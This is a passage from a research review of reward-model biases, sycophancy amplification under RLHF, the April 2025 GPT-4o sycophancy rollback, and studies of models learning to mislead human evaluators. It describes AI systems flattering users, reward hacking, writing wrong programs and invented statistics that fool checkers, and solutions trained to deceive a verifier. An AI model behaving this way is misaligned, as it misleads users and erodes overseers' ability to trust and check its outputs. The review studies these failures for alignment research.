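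With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement with people fell by about 23 and 17 points respectively. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The result for length is less impressive. The reward models favoured padded answers 15 points less often, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. Penalising length uniformly brought their average preference for padding closer to the human rate but did not clearly improve their choices between particular answers. The voters agreed so little that this test may have been unable to detect such an improvement.

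Disagreement rose slightly for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%, though both changes are within the margin of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely because the added feature is always in the losing response, so the model learns to penalise it whether or not people dislike it.

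### What newer reward models do

Overcorrection also shows up in reward models that developers built to avoid favouring long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words unpadded and 477 words padded. A reward model that ignored length would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded.

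Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found that answer length affected them all. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded, sometimes preferring a short wrong one. Fein and colleagues link this to curated training data meant to remove the preference for verbosity. All five models still favoured confident wording, even in wrong answers.

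Other recent tests still find a bias toward longer, more formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on the Skywork data and tested it on RM-Bench, which has a better and a worse answer to each prompt, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. When the better answer had the richer style, the model ranked it first 87.6% of the time. When the styles matched, accuracy was 70.6%. When the worse answer had the richer style, accuracy fell to 42.4%, below chance, because the model's preference for style led it to choose the worse answer.

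*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) selected real Chatbot Arena votes in which the person had preferred the shorter, plainer answer and checked whether five reward models agreed. The models did so in 20.3% to 50.7% of cases. It is hard to tell from these results whether the models exaggerate the usual human preference for longer, more formatted answers, because the test contains only cases in which a person went against that preference. A reward model that had copied the average voter's taste exactly could also do badly.

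One of these models, which agreed with people in 22.9% of cases, belongs to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, as do three of the models in Fein and colleagues' maths test. Whether a reward model favours or penalises length may therefore depend on the task, and a single correction for length could improve results on chat questions but worsen them on maths problems.

### Adjusting leaderboards for style

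Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes, so a preference for style can raise a model's rank as well as its reward. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site began to adjust for this. The standard ranking gives each model m a strength βₘ and fits the strengths to the votes by logistic regression. The adjusted version adds terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z),

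where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ contains the weight of each difference. For length, the difference is

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B),

which LMSYS then normalises. Dividing by the sum means that an extra 20 tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The other three differences are in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Because the regression estimates β and γ together, a model whose wins go with longer answers gets less credit for them.

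Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit advantage in normalised length gives an answer about a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists was therefore due to the length of the answers that contained them.

The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. The top model, ChatGPT-4o-latest, kept its place.

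The adjusted ranking may not be the true one. LMSYS notes that length and quality may have a common cause, such as a worked explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. The regression would then attribute some of the model's real quality to length. Randomised trials that varied only the style would avoid this error, and LMSYS named them as a future step.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to adjust for emoji and emotional tone. With this change, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moved down, and Claude 3.7 moved up. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site dropped the style adjustment from its default ranking of search models in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it added terms for two other biases, including a tendency to favour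 the answer on the left in some comparisons.

### Which errors a human check can catch

The rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues found can be applied to 100 hypothetical pairs in which the answer with the added feature is wrong and the other is right. If the feature is length, the reward model would pick about 60 wrong answers and the human majority about 34, so the majority would disagree with at least 26 of the reward model's 60 errors. If the feature is structure, both would pick about 90 wrong answers. The majority would be right on only about 10 pairs, so it could disagree with at most 10 of the reward model's 90 errors. The experiment did not record which answers were correct, so this is only an illustration.

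When a reward model gives more weight to a feature than people do, showing people the answers it ranks highest can reveal the problem, provided they also see a plainer alternative. If the policy comes to pad every answer, raters who dislike padding can no longer correct it by choosing between its answers, because both options are padded.

Miscalibration counts only disagreements between people and the reward model, so it can't detect a bias they share. Structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five features, and reducing the reward models' preference for it appeared to make them worse by this measure. That preference may be justified, since lists can make an answer easier to use. But if structure also makes errors harder to notice, low miscalibration would not reveal the problem.

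LMArena said that Meta had customised the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). More votes could only have confirmed that users liked the model. Adjusting for tone and emoji lowered its rank because the adjustment accounted for the style of the answers as well as the votes, but this doesn't establish that the answers were less accurate.

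To detect a bias that human raters and models share, researchers need answers whose quality is known independently of the ratings. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji studied how crowdworkers, experts and language models judged machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. According to Zhang and colleagues, answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji could tell these ratings were wrong because they had planted the errors.

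## Agreement with the user: how training enlarges a small rater bias

Agreement with the user is also a surface cue. Users can see at a glance whether an answer supports what they just said, and a model can agree by restating the user's claim. Finding out whether the claim is true takes longer. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Newer data suggest that this preference is weak, but the paper shows mathematically how training can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong tendency in a model.

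### How often raters prefer the more agreeable answer

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three datasets of human choices. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. It also judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a true claim is not a mistake. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items.

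| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | Only the other answer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers acting as users) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

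In most pairs, either both answers inappropriately agreed with the user or neither did. When only one did, these figures imply that people chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

The preference for agreement was much stronger on some topics. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more, because they are more likely to hold the belief in question. This contrast is consistent with their conjecture, since Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their topics and instructions, and across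 all topics the preference for agreement was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena.

Raters may also prefer warmth to having their premises accepted. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

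Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement. But they did not train models on these labels, and the effect of a weak preference depends on how strongly training optimizes for it.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which is Ziegler and colleagues' formula with two answers instead of four. If an agreeing answer has reward r₁ and a correcting answer has reward r₀, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the agreeing one is

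P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₀))).

Solving for the difference in reward gives

r₁ − r₀ = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If raters pick the agreeing and correcting answers equally often, the reward gap between them is zero. If they pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. For many possible answers, Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap in mean reward equals the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where P is the probability that raters pick the agreeing one. The proof assumes unlimited data and choices that the Bradley-Terry model can fit exactly. Under these assumptions, the reward model reproduces the raters' bias at its original strength.

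Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections, if a few of them lose by a wide margin. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But if the reward gap is the log-odds of winning, the average gap is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09.

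Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If the reward model's predicted probabilities are off by ε on average, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the gap can fall short of the raters' bias by at most ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.2, the shortfall is at most 0.125, so a bias of 0.405 would still produce a positive gap.

### How training reweights a model's answers

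Training then looks for the policy π that maximises Ziegler and colleagues' objective, which can be written as

E_π[r] − (1/k) KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E_π is the average over the policy's answers to a prompt and k = 1/β is the optimisation pressure. KL(π ‖ π₀), the average of log(π/π₀), is zero only when the policy matches the original model π₀. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for what is here called k.)

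To find the best policy, define

π_k(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(k r(x, y)) / Z, with Z = E_π₀[e^(kr)].

Taking logarithms gives r = (1/k)[log(π_k/π₀) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective leaves

(1/k) log Z − (1/k) KL(π ‖ π_k).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π_k. The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(kr), and Z rescales the results to add up to 1. Real training only approximates this policy.

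Now let g be any measurable feature of an answer. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The average of g after training is E_π₀[g e^(kr)] / Z. Subtracting the original average gives the covariance theorem:

E_π_k[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov_π₀(g, e^(kr)) / Z.

Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the weight e^(kr) among the original model's answers. Under weak pressure (small k), the change in its frequency is approximately k times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward r.

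The formula becomes simpler when every answer either agrees or corrects. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the false belief, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the original model agrees half the time, and zero when it always or never agrees. This kind of training can only shift probability between answers the model already gives.

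### An example with a 60% preference

Suppose that raters prefer agreeing answers to correcting ones 60% of the time, and that all answers within each group have the same reward. The reward gap between the two groups is then ln 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀ = 1.5^k.

| Agreement with the false belief before training | At pressure 1 | At pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 76% |
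| 1% | 1.5% | 7% |

The raters' preference is the same in both rows and the reward model copies it exactly, so the amplification comes entirely from optimisation. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, by contrast, the network amplified a bias because its labels were noisy.

If a model almost always corrects the user, training has few agreeing answers to promote. Shapira and colleagues say that a model's confidence in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the effect, but this holds only while the pressure is moderate. A pressure of 5 multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.6 in both rows, and at a pressure of about 11, the model that started at 1% would agree half the time.

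Knowing the answer also doesn't guarantee a low p, the rate of agreement after the user has stated the false belief. A model may answer a neutral question correctly and still agree with a user who suggests a different answer.

The same calculation can be applied to the choices in the preference data. If agreement starts at 30%, a pressure of 5 would raise it to 68% with the HH-RLHF preference for inappropriate agreement, 56% with the Chatbot Arena preference and 32% with the Community Alignment preference. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how any real model would behave, because actual rewards vary within each group and depend on much besides agreement.

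That variation can even reverse the effect as pressure grows. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while a tenth of the corrections have a reward of 3 and the rest have 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, so weak pressure favours it, and a model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time reaches 34% at pressure 0.5. At pressure 2, the model mostly gives the corrections with a reward of 3, and agreement falls to 7%. Similarly, a few very highly rated agreeing answers could make a model sycophantic even if corrections score better on average.

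Developers can also use the reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose each answer independently has a probability p of agreeing with the user, and every agreeing answer scores even slightly above every correction. The system then returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N agrees, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 30% and N = 4, that is 76%.

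### Tests with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether actual reward models have such a gap. They took questions about trivia and common misconceptions and added a remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they told a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

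The reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and favoured correction on the rest. The share was similar for all three models, although the largest had over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

Some of the gap may come from style. The model had instructions to confirm the user's answer without admitting it could be wrong, which probably made the agreeing answers sound more assured. Fein and colleagues found all five of their reward models favoured confident wording. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some questions also had no false belief to correct. In one, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

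The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to answers that a different model had written without either instruction. Larger values of N made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less likely on prompts with a negative gap. The method partly guarantees this result, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, but the result does show that a gap measured on instructed answers carries over to ordinary ones. In a separate comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the same model before that training.

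### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

If training rewards agreement with false beliefs, a developer could subtract something from the reward for it. Shapira and colleagues work out how much. They look for the policy that stays closest to the normally trained one while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the original model did. The solution is to train on the corrected reward r − λA, where A is 1 for an answer that agrees with a false belief and 0 otherwise, and

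λ = max{0, (1/k) ln(m₁/m₀)}.

In the example with a 60% preference, λ is ln 1.5 at any pressure. The penalty cancels the gap, so the model that started at 30% agreement stays at 30%. It is the smallest correction in that it leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. It is designed only to prevent an increase in sycophancy, so the original model's sycophancy remains.

The researchers derived this penalty but did not test it. They report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward during best-of-N selection. To use the penalty in training, a developer must know which prompts contain a false belief and be able to detect agreement, including agreement by selective emphasis. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty is therefore most useful when raters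 could recognise a false belief but reward agreement anyway, and least useful when nobody has noticed the error.

### Whether preference training is the main source

Measurements during training show mixed results. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. They used three benchmarks to measure how often the models abandoned correct answers under pushback, mirrored users' opinions and protected users' self-image.

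The models were already sycophantic before preference training. Their sycophancy scores after learning to imitate example answers were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It increased Tülu 3's mirroring of opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%, but reduced how often the model abandoned correct answers from 50.9% to 45.1%. OLMo 3's largest rise in opinion mirroring came after preference training, in a stage that rewards automatically checkable answers.

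This is good evidence against treating preference training as the sole or main cause in these models. It is compatible with the covariance theorem, under which training can raise or lower sycophancy depending on the reward. The theorem also takes the original model's behaviour as given, and imitation training evidently shapes much of that behaviour. On the opinion test, SmolLM3 already agreed with users 91.8% of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, human preferences could also have influenced the models indirectly, because preference-trained models wrote many of the example answers.

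In another experiment, agreement grew with the amount of optimisation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions emphasised either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those rewarded for its opposite. The difference was 1.66 points after 500 steps and 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to reward sycophancy. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

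### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

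The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The covariance theorem shows how this could happen. Under weak pressure, the effects of separate reward signals on agreement add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreement has a covariance of −0.02 with the primary reward and +0.06 with user feedback. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the total is −0.004 and agreement falls. At 70%, the total is +0.004 and agreement rises. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or separate tests of each change, so its explanation remains an informed assessment by the company that trained the model.

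OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and none of the company's deployment evaluations tracked it. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

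The user trial was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just become part of the reward. If users reward agreement, a model trained to please them will also do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. The expert testers, who judged the model differently, were the ones who noticed that something seemed off.

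By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

### How user feedback differs from paid rating

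The episode is weaker evidence about paid raters, who typically compare answers under written guidelines. A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question, usually without seeing another answer, and only if that person chooses to give one.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on a similar signal, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Users gave it to about one message in a thousand, often as a friendly end to a conversation. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, the version with the most weight on Love received 28% more Love reactions, but its average helpfulness score was 16% lower. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more Love reactions, and its helpfulness score was 4% lower.

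The chatbot also became more cheerful and started saying goodbye too early. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a Love reaction. The share of the chatbot's responses containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. In some conversations, the most strongly optimised version said "bye" on every turn.

Like agreement, a warm farewell is easy to produce and tends to please users however good or bad the earlier answers were. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, so it did little to reward the chatbot for correcting a user who was wrong.

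Meta used such signals more cautiously in its social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that the developers selected example answers for training by predicting which ones would get a thumbs-up or keep the conversation going. The paper describes how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

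## Does training on ratings make wrong answers harder to detect?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of compounding so far in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They showed people answers that a model had written before and after RLHF, and measured the share of wrong answers that people accepted. That share was 18 to 24 percentage points higher after RLHF. The interpretation of this result is disputed because other researchers found that, on one of the two tasks, the model was trained without the information it needed to answer correctly.

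### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward, R*, is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward, which RLHF optimises, is an automatic substitute for that verdict, such as a reward model's score.

They hypothesise that training finds answers that score well on the training reward without being correct, and that these answers also convince people because the reward has inherited people's weaknesses. The second part is far from guaranteed. The evaluators themselves never judge the policy's answers during training, and a trick that exploits an automatic score may look absurd to a person. A 2017 summarisation model, for example, exploited an automatic score called ROUGE by writing summaries that people could barely read.

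### The reading and programming tasks

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens each. Every question had two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. A small model, Llama 2 7B, chose an option and argued for it. The researchers trained this model in two runs, one using a reward model trained on 8,525 human judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other using a reward model trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes.

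The programming experiment used APPS, a benchmark of algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. The model, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, was trained with a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests.

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining evaluators were therefore probably harder to fool than average. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.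 They didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and none of them judged the same question twice.

The researchers sampled 250 questions per dataset. They calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain a rise in the rate. In the reading task, both versions therefore defended the same wrong option, and only their arguments differed.

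| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Mistaken verdicts, before → after | Change in acceptance of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

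The models' actual correctness barely changed. Random guessing would produce 50% mistaken verdicts, so evaluators in the first row did worse than chance.

The last two columns make it possible to check whether the evaluators had simply become more lenient. Accepted answers consist of accepted errors and accepted correct answers. Mistaken verdicts consist of accepted errors and rejected correct answers. Adding the two gives

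accepted answers + mistaken verdicts = 2 × accepted errors + correct answers,

with each term a share of all answers. If correctness does not change, accepted errors rise by half the combined rise in the other two. For programming that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, which accounts for the whole increase in acceptance. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accepted errors rose by about 8 points and accepted correct answers by 1. With the other reading reward, accepted errors rose by about 11 points while accepted correct answers fell by 5. The evaluators had become worse at telling right from wrong.

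Lack of effort doesn't explain it either. Evaluators used the full three minutes to judge answers to the reading questions from both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The samples are fairly small. Both versions were wrong on roughly 100 questions per comparison, so the change in the false positive rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading evaluators and 90% of the programming ones, with p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. Each row also compares a single trained model with its starting point, so it is hard to say how much the effect would vary between training runs.

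### Why the programming result fits the thesis best

In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators relied heavily on their own tests to check programs, writing 2.4 per program on average and avoiding complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers then designed the training reward to imitate this habit. They ranked each problem's tests by how many of the starting model's programs passed them and rewarded programs that passed the easiest two. Passing two easy tests takes more effort to check than tone or length, but it serves as a surface cue in the same way.

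The training reward closely imitated evaluators' verdicts, correlating with them at 0.59, nearly as well as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

These numbers also imply that the evaluators and the training reward tended to accept the same wrong programs. If only correctness linked them, their correlation would be the product of each one's correlation with correctness, which could not exceed 0.49. The observed correlation is 0.59, so something else must also have made them agree. A correct program passes every test and always earns the training reward, so the extra agreement can only come from wrong programs. Unless the difference is a sampling accident, evaluators were more likely to accept a wrong program if it passed the two easy tests.

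Training then pushed the policy towards those programs. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. The evaluator found the error in the starting model's program because its structure was clear. The trained model's program used hard-to-follow nested loops, so the evaluator relied on writing tests, and the program passed them all.

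In general, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow after training. They also had fewer lines that could obviously crash on unusual inputs, and evaluators often looked for such lines first.

In this experiment, the researchers wrote the evaluators' shortcut into the reward by hand because they had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. The experiment therefore tests what happens once a reward contains the shortcut, but not whether a reward model would learn it from ratings.

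Other researchers had built a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect faulty code from a deliberately backdoored model. It scored 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe as an automated check on their trained model's programs, but it did little better than guessing.

### Training on correct answers instead

To see whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. The answers were correct more often, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. Programming evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated.

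The reading result is less reassuring than it looks. The true reward depended only on which option the model chose, so it did not encourage the model to argue well for that option. The model's arguments were often unconvincing, and evaluators frequently answered "not sure". The researchers counted "not sure" as not accepting the answer, which lowers the false positive rate even when the evaluator has not found the mistake.

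Rewarding correct answers can make a model's work harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths problems, rewarding it only for the right final answer. Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. The solutions grew longer, included several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. The published figures are for overall accuracy, so the contractors may have accepted more wrong solutions, rejected more correct ones, or both.

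Kirchner and colleagues reversed the trend by also rewarding solutions that a much smaller AI model scored as convincing, while repeatedly retraining that small model to spot errors. Contractors became better at judging the solutions over successive rounds, although the model writing them solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. The same procedure also trained the model to write wrong solutions that the small model would accept, and contractors found these increasingly hard to judge. This supports the idea that errors that fool an automatic judge can also fool people. But the researchers had rewarded deception on purpose, and they warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

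### What the re-analysis found

For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR's blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) ran the experiment's code for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. As in the original experiment, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. Even before RLHF, the model answered B 88.5% of the time.

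The cause appeared to be that the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer. It classified the text as insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. A model that correctly answered every question with sufficient text and guessed on the others would score about 57%.

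The reward models scored each argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself. They did not see the story, so they could not check quotations or claims about the plot, and could reward little besides plausibility. A policy that has seen only the opening of a text will often have to invent evidence, and a reward model without the text cannot penalise it for doing so. In one example from the human study, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

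The original paper does not mention the shortened stories. An appendix table lists no story among the reward model's inputs. But it lists none for the policy either, and the policy did receive the story's opening, so readers could easily have assumed the table left the story out for brevity.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. To handle the longer inputs, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B. They also rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards. In this version, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased (the training curves in the appendix show 36% to 70%).

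For programming, they inspected the code but did not repeat the training. About 30–35% of the problem descriptions were cut off, and the model could write at most 384 tokens. The output limit could have encouraged dense programs, which might explain some of the loss of readability that Wen and colleagues attributed to the reward.

### The original authors' reply

The December 2025 version of the re-analysis, on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original authors. They say the reward was flawed by design because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is poor. They call the work a "model organism", meaning a model built to have a problem so that researchers can study it. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that using a reward that can be gamed is not a deliberate attempt to produce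 misbehaviour, because almost any human preference model can be gamed.

They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check every answer against a long article. They argue that this is realistic because popular training software often truncates inputs and many companies lack the computing power for long ones.

The point about intention is fairly strong. The evaluators, unlike the reward model, could consult the passage, so nothing in the reward guaranteed that the arguments would persuade them. The reply is harder to reconcile with the original paper, which said it studied misleading behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". A developer who noticed that the input made most questions unanswerable would normally fix the input, and Llama 2 could have handled about eight times as much text as it received.

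The comparison between the reward model and hurried people is only partly right. Nobody can read a 5,000-token passage properly in three minutes, but a human evaluator can search it for the relevant part, and the reward model was not given the passage. The reply cites earlier experiments in which judges could not see the story either, including those in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations really came from the story.

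### What the re-analysis leaves open

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. In their corrected run, the policy learned to answer more questions correctly, which is good evidence against the claim that RLHF on this task raises approval without improving correctness. But 28% of its answers were still wrong, and no one has measured whether people would find those wrong answers easier or harder to reject than the starting model's.

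The false positive rate could easily rise while the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted falls. Suppose the corrected model's wrong answers had become as convincing as in the original study, with the false positive rate rising from 46.7% to 70.2%. Because the error rate fell from 51% to 28%, accepted errors would still have dropped from about 24% of all answers to 20%. Users would be better off overall, even though compounding would still have occurred.

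It is also unclear why the two runs differed, since the model, the prompts and the length of the stories all changed. As a check, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story mattered for learning to answer correctly. But reward hacking, their term for reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the original reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing information. Llama 2 or the old prompts must also have contributed.

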